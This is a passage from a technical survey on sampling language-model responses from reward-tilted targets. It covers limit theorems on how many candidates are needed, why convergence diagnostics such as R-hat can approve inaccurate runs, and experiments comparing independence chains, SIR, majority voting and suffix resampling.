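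The acceptance rate cannot distinguish these two cases, and statistics computed from the drawn weights can also mislead. *Annealed Importance Sampling* warns that the observed variance of the weights can be small even when the estimates are wildly inaccurate. For the pass/fail reward, the user knows the maximum and can see whether the chain has reached it.

Even after convergence, low acceptance is a problem when the user wants many different responses or an average over them. In the pass/fail example, about five of the 500 draws pass. The chain spends most of its steps on those five responses, so its estimate of, say, the average length of a passing answer is based on about five observations.

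## Limit theorems on how many responses are needed

No selection rule can return a response that the base model never drew. Let B be a set of responses, and let ν be the output distribution of a rule that picks one of M base-model draws. The output can lie in B only if at least one draw does, so

ν(B) ≤ 1 − (1 − π₀(B))^M

As Kurennoy and colleagues point out, this applies even to a rule that can use the exact probability of every response under both distributions. With Gaussian rewards and λσ = 4, half of the responses drawn from the target would score more than four standard deviations above the base model's average, but a rule that picks from 1,000 base-model draws can return such a response at most 3.1 per cent of the time.

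Limit theorems describe how large M must be for such gaps to close, in a sequence of problems where the target moves further from the base model as the budget grows. Under suitable conditions, the critical budget is roughly exp(KL(π_λ ‖ π₀)).

### A lower bound from one missed region

Brown applies the same limit to the chain's time average. Let X₁, …, X_M be the held responses, starting with the first draw. Brown measures the error by

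R_M = max over f of E | (1/M) · [f(X₁) + … + f(X_M)] − π_λ(f) |

where f ranges over all functions with values between −1 and 1. R_M therefore lies between 0 and 2, and a small value means that a single run estimates every such average well.

Take any set B and let f be 1 on B and −1 elsewhere. The true average of f is 2π_λ(B) − 1. If none of the M draws lies in B, the chain never enters B and its time average is exactly −1, which is wrong by 2π_λ(B). This happens with probability (1 − π₀(B))^M, so

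R_M ≥ 2 π_λ(B) (1 − π₀(B))^M

The bound is large when B is likely under the target and rare under the base model. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 draws, taking B to be the responses more than four standard deviations above the average gives R_M ≥ 0.97. Any choice of B gives a valid bound, and lowering the threshold to 3.6 standard deviations raises the bound to 1.12.

### Why the threshold is exponential in the KL divergence

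The divergence κ = KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) is the average of log w(X) when X is drawn from the target. In many large problems, log w(X) is close to this average for nearly every such X, so a typical target response has a weight of around e^κ. The base model therefore produces such responses about e^κ times less often than the target does.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, made this precise for importance sampling. They first consider the version that uses the normalised weights. If M = exp(κ + t) for some t ≥ 0, the expected absolute error for any f between −1 and 1 is at most

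e^(−t/4) + 2 √P( log w(X) > κ + t/2 )

The proof sets aside the responses whose log weight exceeds κ + t/2. The other weights are at most exp(κ + t/2), so their contribution to the estimate has variance at most exp(κ + t/2)/M = e^(−t/2) and standard deviation at most e^(−t/4). The square-root term covers the responses set aside.

Conversely, suppose M is only exp(κ − t). The normalised weights average 1 under the base model, so a base-model draw has a weight above exp(κ − t/2) with probability at most exp(−κ + t/2). The probability that at least one of the M draws has a weight that high is therefore at most e^(−t/2). If log w concentrates around κ under the target, nearly all of the target's probability is on responses with weights above that level, and for large t the pool probably contains none of these responses.

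The self-normalised estimate, which doesn't need Z, has the same threshold. With fewer responses than that, it can be wrong without any visible sign of error. For example, let f be 1 for responses with log weight at most κ − t/2 and 0 for the rest. The true average of f is close to 0, but the estimate is exactly 1 with probability at least 1 − e^(−t/2).

These results depend on the log weight being concentrated. Suppose that 1 per cent of the target lies on responses with a log weight of 1,000, and that the two distributions nearly agree elsewhere. Then κ is about 10 and e^κ about 22,000, but accuracy does not change noticeably around 22,000 draws. The distribution of a single base-model draw is already within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the target, and finding the missing 1 per cent would take around 10^436 draws.

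### The exact condition

The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis doesn't determine what happens at budgets between about exp(κ − s) and exp(κ + s), where s is the standard deviation of log w(X) under the target. When s is 4, these two budgets differ by a factor of about 3,000.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, close the gap with a condition on the whole distribution of the weight. In a sequence of problems with growing M, the pool's average weight divided by Z converges to 1 if and only if

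w(X)/M → 0 in probability, with X drawn from the target

In other words, a target draw must almost always have a weight far below the number of candidates. Beh and colleagues work with probability densities, but their proof also applies to text because it requires only that the weights be independent and average 1.

Brown proves that the same condition is necessary and sufficient for R_M to converge to 0, so importance sampling and the chain's time average succeed or fail on the same sequences of problems. Importance sampling has lower variance once the pool is large, but this doesn't lower the threshold.

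The condition also explains when κ is misleading. κ is an average of log weights, and a few extremely high ones can raise it without moving the rest of the distribution, as in the example with 1 per cent of the target. Beh and colleagues show that negative log weights lower the average by at most 1 nat, so any budget whose logarithm grows faster than κ is enough, with no assumption about concentration.

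### The error profile of the time average

Brown's second theorem describes how the error falls. If κ grows without limit and log w(X)/κ converges to 1, then for any fixed tolerance between 0 and 2,

log(draws needed) / κ → 1

The limit does not depend on the tolerance, so on a logarithmic scale the error drops abruptly from 2 to 0. Brown calls this a logarithmic cutoff.

To see inside the drop, write the budget as

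M = exp(κ + z s)

where s is again the standard deviation of log w(X), and z is the number of these standard deviations by which log M exceeds κ. Suppose also that s grows without limit and that [log w(X) − κ]/s converges to a standard normal distribution. Then

R_M → 2 (1 − Φ(z))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At z = 0, when the budget is e^κ, the error is 1, half its maximum. It falls to 0.32 at z = 1 and 0.05 at z = 2.

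In the formula, 1 − Φ(z) is the probability that a target draw has a weight above M, which is the share of the target that the chain misses. The factor of 2 appears because f ranges from −1 to 1. If a region has a typical weight v and holds a share p of the target, the base model proposes it about Mp/v times, which is many times when v is far below M and almost never when v is far above it. Whether the chain covers a region is uncertain only for weights close to M, and the share of the target with such weights vanishes as s grows.

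A chain could also fail by drawing a response with a very large weight and staying on it for the rest of the run. This is rare enough to ignore in the limit, since the chance of drawing any weight above 100M in M attempts is at most 1 in 100.

### Returning a single response

A user who wants one response needs a different theorem. Kurennoy and colleagues consider every rule that returns one of M independent draws, including rules with full knowledge of both distributions, and ask how close to the target the output distribution can be. Under the same scaling, M = exp(κ + z s) with s growing, the smallest achievable total variation distance converges to

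1 − Ψ(z)

where Ψ is the limiting distribution function of [log w(X) − κ]/s. It need not be normal, but when it is, the limit is 1 − Φ(z). At a budget of e^κ, even the best rule then has an error of one half.

The chain and SIR both attain this limit. The dominance theorem still holds at every finite budget, but near the threshold almost all of the error comes from responses missing from the pool, which no rule for choosing from the pool can reduce. The remaining options are to draw more responses, improve the proposal or accept a weaker target. For KL(ν ‖ π_λ), Kurennoy and colleagues prove only a lower limit, −log Ψ(z), and do not claim that either method reaches it.

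Brown's limit is twice this one in the normal case, although the two measure different errors. Total variation compares the distribution of one returned response, over many repetitions of the whole procedure, with the target. R_M also includes the randomness within a single run. If the base model equals the target, a single draw has a total variation distance of 0, but using it as an estimate gives an expected error of 1 for a function that is 1 on half of the target's probability and −1 on the other half. The two limits agree up to the factor of 2 because, as s grows, the chain either visits a region so often that the noise averages out or does not visit it at all.

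The single-response error does not fall abruptly when measured against M rather than log M. Brown proves that if the held response's distribution is at distance d from the target after n steps from a base-model start, then the distance after kn steps is at least d^k. A chain still at distance 0.9 after 100 steps will therefore be at a distance of at least about 0.35 after 1,000. Reaching distance 0.1 takes at least about 22 times as many steps as reaching 0.9.

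### How the threshold depends on the reward coefficient

Reward-tilted targets belong to a class called exponential families, for which Chatterjee and Diaconis work out κ explicitly. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the average reward under π_λ, and the second derivative is the variance of the reward under π_λ. Write m(λ) for the average. Since log w(y) = λ r(y) − log Z,

κ = λ m(λ) − log Z

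Differentiating gives m(λ) + λ m′(λ) − m(λ), so

dκ/dλ = λ · Var_{π_λ}(r)

For Gaussian rewards, the variance is σ² at every λ, so κ = λ²σ²/2. The spread s is λσ. The table shows approximate budgets and the limiting errors.

| z | M at λσ = 2 | M at λσ = 3 | M at λσ = 4 | Time-average error (maximum 2) | Single-response error (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 55 | 1.68 | 0.84 |
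| 0 | 7 | 90 | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 55 | 1,800 | 160,000 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 400 | 36,000 | 8.9 million | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Doubling λ multiplies κ by four, so a budget scale of 7 becomes 3,000. The budgets for small errors grow even faster than those in the middle row, because the spread s also increases with λ.

In Brown's main Gaussian example, the proposal is a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and the target is the same distribution shifted by a vector μ. This is the same problem in different notation, because the shift is a tilt by a linear reward, with λσ equal to the length of μ. If μ shifts every coordinate by 1, the critical budget is exp(d/2).

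Suppose the reward has a maximum that the base model reaches with probability b. As λ rises, the target concentrates on the top-scoring responses, the variance of the reward falls to zero, and κ levels off at log(1/b). For an answer checker with a base pass rate of 1 per cent, the budget scale therefore never exceeds 100. There is no normal profile in this case, because the log weight hardly varies under the target. At very large λ, the chain's total variation error is the probability that no draw passes, which is 37 per cent at 100 draws.

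### Response length

Longer responses raise the threshold if the reward adds up over their parts. Suppose a response has N reasoning steps, each sound with probability 0.5 independently of the others, and the reward is the number of sound steps. At λ = 0.85, each step is sound with probability 0.7 under the target. This is equivalent to one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, in which they draw from a binomial distribution with success probability 0.5 and target one with 0.7. Each step adds 0.082 nats to κ, so e^κ is about 61 for 50 steps, 3,700 for 100 and 14 million for 200.

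The variances of independent scores add, which makes κ proportional to N and s proportional to √N. The budget is then exponential in length, with a correction that is large in absolute terms but small in the exponent. Calculations based on the variance of the weights overstate the need. For 100 steps they suggest 2.8 million draws, 750 times e^κ. (Going two standard deviations above κ for safety would cost even more than that, about 9 million.)

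Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version that doesn't require independence, for a sequence of systems of growing size. If the size of the reward and log Z both grow in proportion to N, and log Z divided by N approaches a smooth function of λ, then the logarithm of the required budget grows in proportion to N. The theorem excludes values of λ at which the average reward per part jumps in the limit. Physicists call these jumps first-order phase transitions.

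So many responses are needed because the sampler judges only complete ones. In the reasoning example, a sampler that could choose steps separately would make each one sound with probability 0.7 and produce an exact target draw in N steps. Kurennoy and colleagues describe a similar case for combined models, in which they join N independent two-token pieces. Each piece adds about 0.032 nats, so 500 pieces require roughly ten million complete responses to reach the threshold. A sequential sampler that looks up the probability mass of each continuation is exact and needs a number of model evaluations proportional to N, but nobody has those probability masses for ordinary text.

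A single reward for the whole response can avoid the exponential cost. Suppose that a judge gives every response a score within a fixed range of width R, whatever its length. The variance of such a score is at most R²/4 under any distribution, and integrating the formula for dκ/dλ gives

κ ≤ λ²R²/8

For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 4, κ is at most 2 nats, so e^κ is at most 7.4 whether the response is a paragraph or a book. When κ stays bounded along a sequence of problems, Beh and colleagues' result implies that any budget that grows without limit is enough, however slowly.

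Dividing a summed reward by N does not solve the problem, because it has the same effect as dividing λ by N. In the reasoning example with 100 steps, each step would then be sound with probability 0.502.

### Using the theorems with a fixed budget

A user with 64 responses per prompt can solve the formulas for the largest usable λ. If the rewards are Gaussian, κ equals log 64, or 4.16, at λσ = 2.9, where the limiting single-response error is one half. Reaching z = 1 requires λ²σ²/2 + λσ to be at most 4.16, which limits λσ to about 2.05. Reaching z = 2 lowers the limit to about 1.5.

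These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The theorems describe the limit as s grows without bound, and they don't establish how close a problem with s = 2 is to that limit. Doubling the budget makes no difference in the limit, because log 2 is negligible next to s, but at s = 2 it raises z by 0.35, which a user would notice.

Kurennoy and colleagues also prove bounds for finite budgets. A rule can return y only if the base model draws it, so ν(y) is at most M π₀(y). If w(y) exceeds M, the output probability of y is too low by at least (w(y) − M) π₀(y), and adding these shortfalls gives

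total variation distance ≥ E[ max{0, w(Y) − M} ]

where Y is a base-model draw. For Gaussian rewards at the middle of the threshold, with budgets of 7, 90 and 3,000, this minimum is 0.34, 0.38 and 0.40, compared with a limiting error of 0.50. Their upper bound for the chain at λσ = 4 and 3,000 draws is 0.65. The limit is a fair guide here, but with an uncertainty that the limit theorem doesn't supply. For 64 draws at λσ = 2.05, where the limit predicts an error of 0.16, the minimum is 0.09.

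Applying any of these results requires knowing κ or the upper tail of the rewards. Estimating κ from the pool can't reveal that the pool is too small. The natural importance sampling estimate of κ, which Phan and colleagues track, is log M minus the entropy of the pool's weights. Entropy is never negative, so the estimated e^κ never exceeds M, however large the true value is.

### Diagnostics that approve inaccurate runs

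Users of Markov chains usually check convergence from the chains' output. The most common check, R-hat, runs several independent chains and tests whether they agree. For chains of length k and a quantity f, let S² be the average variance of f within the chains and V the variance of the chains' means. Then

R-hat = √[ (k − 1)/k + V/S² ]

If the chains have settled in different places, V is large and so is R-hat. A value close to 1 counts as evidence of convergence.

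Chains from the independence sampler can agree because they have all missed the same region. In the earlier example, there are four ordinary responses and a fifth, E, with a base probability of one in a billion and a reward of 25. At λ = 1, E holds 97 per cent of the target. If four chains make 1,000 draws each, the probability that none of them draws E is 0.999996. In that case, all four sample from the target restricted to A, B, C and D, and their average reward is near 1.2, when the true value is about 24.3. R-hat for the reward is typically about 1.004.

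Brown proves that this failure is general by comparing a sampler for the intended target with a sampler for an alternative target, whose weights are the same up to a constant factor except on a rare set B. Both samplers receive the same proposals and random numbers. As long as no proposal lies in B, they accept and reject the same proposals and produce identical output, so any diagnostic computed from that output gives the same result for both. If the chains have converged to the alternative target, the diagnostic indicates convergence for both samplers, even though the intended sampler's run is inaccurate.

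Suppose that the averages of f under the two targets differ by Δ, and choose a margin δ smaller than Δ. The probability that the diagnostic approves while every chain's average is wrong by at least Δ − δ is no less than

P(approval under the alternative target) − P(some chain there misses its own average by more than δ) − ρ_B

where ρ_B is the probability that any of the proposals, counted over all chains, lies in B. In a sequence of problems where B becomes rare enough and the alternative chains converge, the probability of false approval by R-hat tends to 1.

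The argument applies to any test of the chains' output, not just R-hat. Examining the rejected candidates and their raw weights would not help either, because they are also identical when no proposal lies in B. Running more chains helps only by adding draws, which raises the chance that a proposal lies in B.

Chatterjee and Diaconis report a similar problem with the estimated variance in importance sampling. They prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance is likely to fall below that tolerance by a sample size that does not depend on the base model or the target, although the number of samples actually needed can be arbitrarily large. Their bound on that sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows a flaw only in principle. The practical evidence comes from a simulation of the 100-step example with up to a million draws, in which the estimated standard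 deviation stayed fairly small and understated the actual error.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest using the largest weight in the pool as a share of the total instead, averaged over repeated pools. With a reward-tilted target, this needs only the rewards. If importance sampling has converged, the share must be small, so a pool in which one response holds a third of the weight is a warning. In large systems where log w concentrates, a small share is also good evidence that the budget is sufficient. But they also give a counterexample, in which the target puts about half its probability on one of N outcomes that are equally likely under the sampler. Until the sampler draws that outcome, all the weights are equal and the largest share is 1/M. The test fails on E for the same reason, since a pool of 4,000 draws without E has a largest share of about 0.2 per cent.

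## Experiments on enumerable problems and on language models

Measuring how far a sampler's output distribution is from its target requires the probability of every response under both distributions. A computer can calculate these probabilities when there are a few thousand possible responses, or even a million. For ordinary text, nobody knows Z, and a thousand runs of a sampler will usually return a thousand different responses, too little repetition to estimate the probability of any one of them. Researchers therefore either measure the error exactly on small response sets, or use full responses and measure something else, such as the share of correct answers, which can rise without the output getting closer to the target.

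A limited literature search in October 2026 found no direct test of the method. Such a test would draw whole proposals from an unmodified language model, accept or reject them on the reward difference alone, and repeat this for several values of λ. Chang and Ye prove convergence under the same acceptance rule, but for sampling the random noise that an image generator starts from. The closest experiments on text change the proposal, the target or both.

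| Study | Proposal | Target | Candidates per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurennoy and colleagues | Whole responses from a token-by-token mixture of specialist models | The same mixture taken over complete responses | Up to 51 on small problems, 17 on full responses |
| Gareev and colleagues | Whole texts from a truncated model that rescales at every token | The truncated model rescaled once | About 500 |
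| Faria and colleagues | A new ending for the current translation | Translation quality alone | 128 |
| Faria and Smith | A new ending for the current response | Reward-tilted base model | 1,024 or 4,096 |

### Exact errors on small problems

Kurennoy and colleagues start from specialist models, each tuned for one goal. To choose a token, their proposal raises each specialist's next-token probabilities to a fixed power, with the powers adding up to one. It then multiplies the results together and divides these products by their sum over all tokens. The target combines the probabilities of complete responses in the same way, but is rescaled only once. A response's weight is the product of the sums used to rescale its tokens, so the acceptance rule uses no reward. Each sum is at most 1 and is smaller when the specialists' next-token probabilities differ more.

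The chain's decisions depend only on weights, which makes exact calculation feasible. Responses with the same weight keep the proportions they had under the proposal q, so after n steps the probability of y is q(y) · f_n(ρ(y)) for some function f_n of the weight. One more step gives

f_{n+1}(v) = f_n(v) · [1 − A(v)] + E[ f_n(ρ(Y′)) · min{1, v/ρ(Y′)} ]

where A(v) is the acceptance probability from a response of weight v, and Y′ is a draw from q. The first term is the probability of staying after a rejection and the second is the probability of arriving.

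The same shortcut would work for a reward-tilted target and would need only the distribution of the base model's rewards. Anyone with a stored pool of scored responses could run the missing test on it, at any number of values of λ, without calling the language model again. The result would describe the pool rather than the base model, and the two would differ more at large λ because the pool lacks the rarest high rewards.

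In the main set of small problems, three artificial specialists write responses of 3, 6 or 10 tokens with a vocabulary of four, so the largest problem has about a million possible responses. Kurennoy and colleagues draw the specialists' probabilities at random from distributions that differ in how peaked they make them. They average results over 20 random problems per setting, or 10 for the longest responses. The last column of the table gives the value of λσ at which Gaussian rewards would produce the same starting divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π_λ), which equals λ²σ²/2 for Gaussian rewards.

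| Setting | Tokens | KL of the proposal, nats | KL after one step | KL after eight steps | Removed by the first step | Equivalent λσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6 | 0.034 | 0.0017 | below 0.0001 | 95.0% | 0.26 |
| Short | 3 | 0.042 | 0.0024 | below 0.0001 | 94.4% | 0.29 |
| Base | 6 | 0.154 | 0.022 | below 0.0001 | 85.9% | 0.55 |
| Long | 10 | 0.270 | 0.060 | 0.0008 | 77.6% | 0.73 |
| Peaked | 6 | 0.603 | 0.181 | 0.0089 | 70.0% | 1.10 |

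The first step removes less of the error when the proposal starts further from the target. With nine candidates, the chain has a lower average KL than SIR in every setting, as the dominance theorem requires. In the flat, short and base settings, the chain with nine candidates also has a lower KL than SIR with 51. But all these problems are mild, since the hardest corresponds to λσ of about 1.1 and acceptance in the Gaussian calculations becomes very rare at 3 or 4.

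A chain can also start from a greedy response, which is built by choosing the most probable token at each position. This start is further from the target than a random draw, but after eight steps of the chain the average KL is below 0.012 in every setting. As the chain approaches the target, the expected reward can fall while the regularised objective J improves, because the chain moves closer to the reference distribution.

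Kurennoy and colleagues also prove how quickly the errors shrink as two specialists become nearly identical, and check the result on a problem with 27 responses. For specialists that differ by an amount δ, the KL divergence of SIR's output shrinks as δ⁴ whatever the budget, while that of the chain's output shrinks as δ^(4M) with M candidates. Halving δ therefore divides SIR's error by 16 and the chain's by 256 with two candidates or 4,096 with three. The log weights in this problem vary by order δ². With a reward-tilted target they vary by order λ, so for small λ the same reasoning gives errors of order λ² for SIR and λ^(2M) for the chain. The chain has this advantage for targets close to the base model, where both errors are already small.

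### Other samplers with the same budget

Like SIR, sequential Monte Carlo and replica exchange are alternatives to independence Metropolis-Hastings. Sequential Monte Carlo generates several responses at once, one token at a time, and periodically copies the promising partial responses and drops the others. Replica exchange runs several chains side by side, some with easier targets, and swaps states between them. The next table gives total variation distances for one problem from each of three settings, at a computing budget equal to nine complete responses. The distances are estimated after grouping responses into 32 bins by weight, which can only lower them.

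| Method | Base | Peaked | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected proposal | 0.238 | 0.516 | 0.302 |
| Independence chain | 0.0025 | 0.038 | 0.0076 |
| SIR | 0.030 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, copying when weights become uneven | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| Replica exchange between weaker and stronger weights | 0.015 | 0.110 | 0.033 |
| Replica exchange between shorter and longer texts | 0.010 | 0.116 | 0.053 |
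| Highest weight of nine | 0.472 | 0.215 | 0.412 |
| Draws from the target itself | 0.0022 | 0.0015 | 0.0022 |

The last row gives the sampling noise of the measurement, and in the base problem the chain's estimate is almost indistinguishable from it. Always taking the response with the highest weight, which is best-of-n applied to weights, does worse than no correction in two of the three problems. Across 23 problems, the chain is always closer to the target than SIR, and it has the lowest estimate of all the methods in 17. Sequential Monte Carlo clearly beats the chain in one peaked problem, by 0.0145. With 36 responses' worth of computing, the chain and replica exchange are both too close to the noise for this measure to separate them.

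The ranking may not hold for rewards. Sequential Monte Carlo benefits from weights that build up token by token, as they do for mixtures of models. When only the finished response receives a reward, all partial responses have equal weight until the end, and the method reduces to SIR unless partial responses are also scored.

### Short continuations from trained models

The next experiment uses real specialists but keeps the response set small enough to enumerate. Kurennoy and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small open model from Google, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. They trained one version to favor correct answers and the other to favor short ones. For 50 test questions, they enumerated continuations of up to four tokens, allowing only the eight most likely tokens under the original model at each step. This gives 4,096 continuations, or fewer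 if some end early. They did this both at the start of the answer and halfway through an answer written by the original model.

At the halfway point, where the two specialists have equal weight, the proposal has an average KL divergence of 0.00131 nats from the target. With two candidates, the chain removes 96.8 per cent of this divergence and SIR removes 76.0 per cent. The chain is closer to the target with three candidates than SIR is with nine.

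These percentages describe a very small error. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.00131 nats means the two distributions differ by at most 0.026 in total variation, on average over the questions. Gaussian rewards would give the same divergence at λσ = 0.05. The two methods' percentages are also closer at the start of the answer, where, with equal weights and nine candidates, the chain removes 91 per cent of the initial KL and SIR removes 84 per cent.

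Across both positions and three weightings, the chain's average advantage at nine candidates ranges from 0.0000046 to 0.00017 nats. All six confidence intervals exclude zero, but a few questions account for most of the difference. At the start of the answer, a single question contributes about 98 per cent of the total for two of the three weightings, and the median advantage is below a ten-millionth of a nat. The experiment confirms the ordering on trained models, but the difference is too small to matter in practice at this scale.

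### Full answers to mathematics questions

Kurennoy and colleagues test complete answers on all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set. For each question and each of three weightings, they draw eight separate pools of 17 responses, 538,152 responses in all, without truncating unlikely tokens. They cannot compute the output distribution here, so they use the lower bound on improvement, which they can compute from the recorded weights alone. Improvement means closer agreement with the specialists, measured by a weighted sum of KL divergences to them. At 17 candidates, the 95 per cent lower limits are 0.742, 1.644 and 1.330 nats as the weight on accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

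These limits hold for both SIR and the chain. They also show that the proposal starts at least that far from the target, which for Gaussian rewards corresponds to λσ of about 1.2 to 1.8. The full answers are therefore a much stronger test than the four-token continuations.

The chain accepts between 46 and 54 per cent of its proposals over the first eight steps, and between 41 and 51 per cent over the first 16. Acceptance is therefore still falling, as expected in a short run that starts from the proposal. For Gaussian weights with the same average divergence, the long-run rate would be lower, below 20 per cent in the middle weighting. But these figures average over questions, and many questions may have almost equal weights while a few have very unequal ones. The weights also cannot exceed 1, whereas those for a reward-tilted target have no known upper limit unless the reward has a known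 maximum.

The accuracy figures, in per cent, are as follows.

| Weight on accuracy | Uncorrected | Chain, 3 candidates | Chain, 17 | SIR, 17 | Majority vote, 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.50 | 89.26 | 89.68 | 89.64 | 91.24 |
| 0.50 | 88.88 | 90.09 | 90.15 | 90.17 | 91.31 |
| 0.75 | 89.16 | 90.16 | 90.29 | 90.42 | 91.48 |

Three candidates raise accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and shorten the returned answers by 11 to 26 tokens. Fourteen more candidates add at most 0.4 points. The chain and SIR differ by at most 0.14 points at every budget, and every confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The chain returns responses with log weights 0.05 to 0.12 nats higher on average, as expected from the proof for two selectors working on the same pool, but this effect is too small to change how many answers are right.

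Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer in the pool, is 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than the chain at 17 candidates, and its responses are 12 to 36 tokens longer. This accuracy gap doesn't mean the chain failed, because even an exact draw from the target is correct only with the probability that the target assigns to correct answers. That holds even when the correct answer is clearly the most common one. Majority voting is the better choice for finding the most common answer. The chain is useful when the spread of responses matters, or when responses have no short final answer to count.

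### Helpfulness, harmlessness and cost

The second full-response experiment has more mixed results. It combines a helpful and a harmless specialist on conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of human preferences about assistant replies. Two small reward models score the output, and these scores are only proxies for human preferences. The specialists disagree less than in the mathematics experiment. The lower limits on improvement are 0.063, 0.280 and 0.158 nats as the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The chain accepts 69 to 76 per cent of proposals over 16 steps.

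With 17 candidates, the chain lowers the helpfulness score by 0.077 to 0.114 and raises the harmlessness score by 0.042 to 0.090. Combining the two scores with the same weights as the specialists gives a worse result at helpfulness weights of 0.5 and 0.75, and no detectable change at 0.25. SIR's combined scores are statistically indistinguishable from the chain's.

A sampler can improve the objective it targets while lowering this combined score, because the two differ. The target rewards agreement between specialists, and even with perfect specialists the objective would include a KL penalty. Imperfect specialists add further error. Kurennoy and colleagues construct a case where every additional candidate moves the output closer to the specialists' joint target and further from the optimum for the true rewards. A reward-tilted target has the same problem when the reward model is wrong, and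 drawing more candidates cannot fix it.

Waiting time grows more slowly than the number of candidates because one graphics processor can generate them in parallel. On a single Nvidia H200, three candidates per mathematics question increase the average waiting time by 16 to 20 per cent, and nine increase it by 29 to 35 per cent. For the conversations, the increases are about 11 and 18 per cent. The number of generated tokens still grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates. These timings are for one prompt at a time, and the increases would probably be larger on a busy server, where other people's prompts would already fill the processor.

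### Earlier uses of the independence sampler

The mixture experiments build on a 2024 method that Gareev and colleagues used to test whether the distortion from top-k and top-p sampling does harm. They ran the independence sampler on four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at eight settings of k and eight of p. For each combination they generated 100,000 texts, divided them among 200 chains and kept each chain's final text. They preferred independent proposals to word-by-word edits partly because heavy truncation can leave no path of small edits between two permitted texts.

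Gareev and colleagues used MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two collections of text, to compare the corrected and distorted texts with human writing. In most configurations, the corrected texts scored lower than the distorted ones from ordinary truncated samplers. They were also shorter and more repetitive. The acceptance ratio may explain why they were shorter. A text's weight is the product of the probability mass that truncation kept at each token, so it tends to fall with every additional token. If truncation keeps 96 per cent of the mass at each step, a chain that holds a text of 10 tokens accepts one of 100 tokens only 2.5 per cent of the time, even though a reader would have no reason to prefer the shorter text. The MAUVE scores suggest that this target was not worth reaching, though they cannot show whether 500 candidates were enough to reach it.

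Kurennoy and colleagues say that Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) used the independence sampler in the same way in *A probability-quality trade-off in aligned language models and its relation to sampling adaptors*, proposing texts from a model that rescales at every token and targeting a distribution that rescales once. Eikema and colleagues had earlier compared the independence sampler with quasi-rejection sampling, a version of rejection sampling that uses a guessed bound.

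### Keeping part of the current response

Suffix resampling gives up independent proposals in the hope of more useful ones. Suppose that the current response y has |y| tokens, counting the marker that ends it. The sampler picks a cut point uniformly from the |y| positions, keeps the prefix s before the cut, and lets the base model write a new ending. Let u be the old ending and u′ the new one. The probability of choosing this cut and writing u′ is

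(1/|y|) · π₀(u′ | s)

The reverse move, from the new response y′ back to y with the same cut, has probability (1/|y′|) · π₀(u | s). The two responses share the prefix, so their target probabilities have the ratio

π₀(u′ | s) exp(λ r(y′)) / [ π₀(u | s) exp(λ r(y)) ]

Multiplying this by the reverse probability and dividing by the forward one cancels both endings' probabilities, which leaves

a(y → y′) = min{ 1, (|y|/|y′|) · exp(λ [r(y′) − r(y)]) }

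Detailed balance holds for each cut point separately, and therefore for all of them together. The acceptance rule differs from the independence sampler's only by the length factor |y|/|y′|, which is needed because a longer response has more places to cut, so the sampler chooses each cut point less often. With equal rewards, the chain accepts a move from 100 tokens to 200 half the time and always accepts the move back. An implementation that omits the factor converges to a distribution proportional to |y| · π_λ(y), which favours long responses.

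This rule applies to the reward-tilted target in the QAlign method of Faria and Smith. For the main target in *Quest*, which leaves out the base model, the ratio also contains π₀(u | s)/π₀(u′ | s). *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) cuts and regenerates in a similar way but has no reward model. Its target is the base model's distribution raised to a power α and rescaled. Since π₀^α = π₀ · exp((α − 1) log π₀), this is a reward-tilted target whose reward is the response's log-probability, with λ = α − 1. The method also allows proposals from another model or at a lower temperature, but then the probabilities no longer cancel.

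### What a good prefix gains and what it costs

In the earlier example, a response has 100 independent reasoning steps, each sound with probability 0.5 under the base model and 0.7 under the target at λ = 0.85. The independence sampler replaces all 100 steps at once and accepts about 0.3 per cent of proposals at stationarity. Suffix resampling cuts before a randomly chosen step, so it often replaces only a few steps. It accepts 11 per cent of all proposals, and 80 per cent of those that rewrite only the last step. It also generates about half as much text per proposal on average.

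However, the sampler rarely changes the beginning of the response. It can change the first step only when it cuts at the very start, which happens once in 100 proposals, and it then accepts the result as rarely as the independence sampler does. At stationarity, it replaces the first step about once in 30,000 proposals, compared with about once in 300 for the independence sampler. If a response takes a wrong approach in its opening lines but scores reasonably well, the chain may spend the whole run revising the ending, while the acceptance rate shows no sign of a problem.

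In translation experiments, Faria and colleagues found that once their chain reaches a good translation, it accepts only small changes, which slows exploration. They also found that many accepted proposals are exact repeats, because few continuations are likely when only a few words of the sentence remain. They suggest cutting the sentence near its end less often, or raising the temperature.

### Results against independent draws

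*Quest* covers translation between English and German and between English and Russian, in both directions, with two 7-billion-parameter models. The reward is a transformed score from CometKiwi-XL, which rates a translation without a human reference. Faria and colleagues ran 128 steps at values of λ from 1 to 100 and compared the results with 128 ordinary draws from the same model. They used a second measure, xCOMET-XL, which uses a reference translation, to avoid judging the sampler by the score it optimises.

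The chain gave a better balance of quality and diversity in six of the eight combinations of model and direction. The largest gains were up to 2 points, between English and Russian. Ordinary draws gave better quality than the chain from German into English, especially on longer texts. Many of the chain's translations did not appear in a separate set of 512 ordinary draws, so the chain reached texts that the model rarely produces in ordinary sampling.

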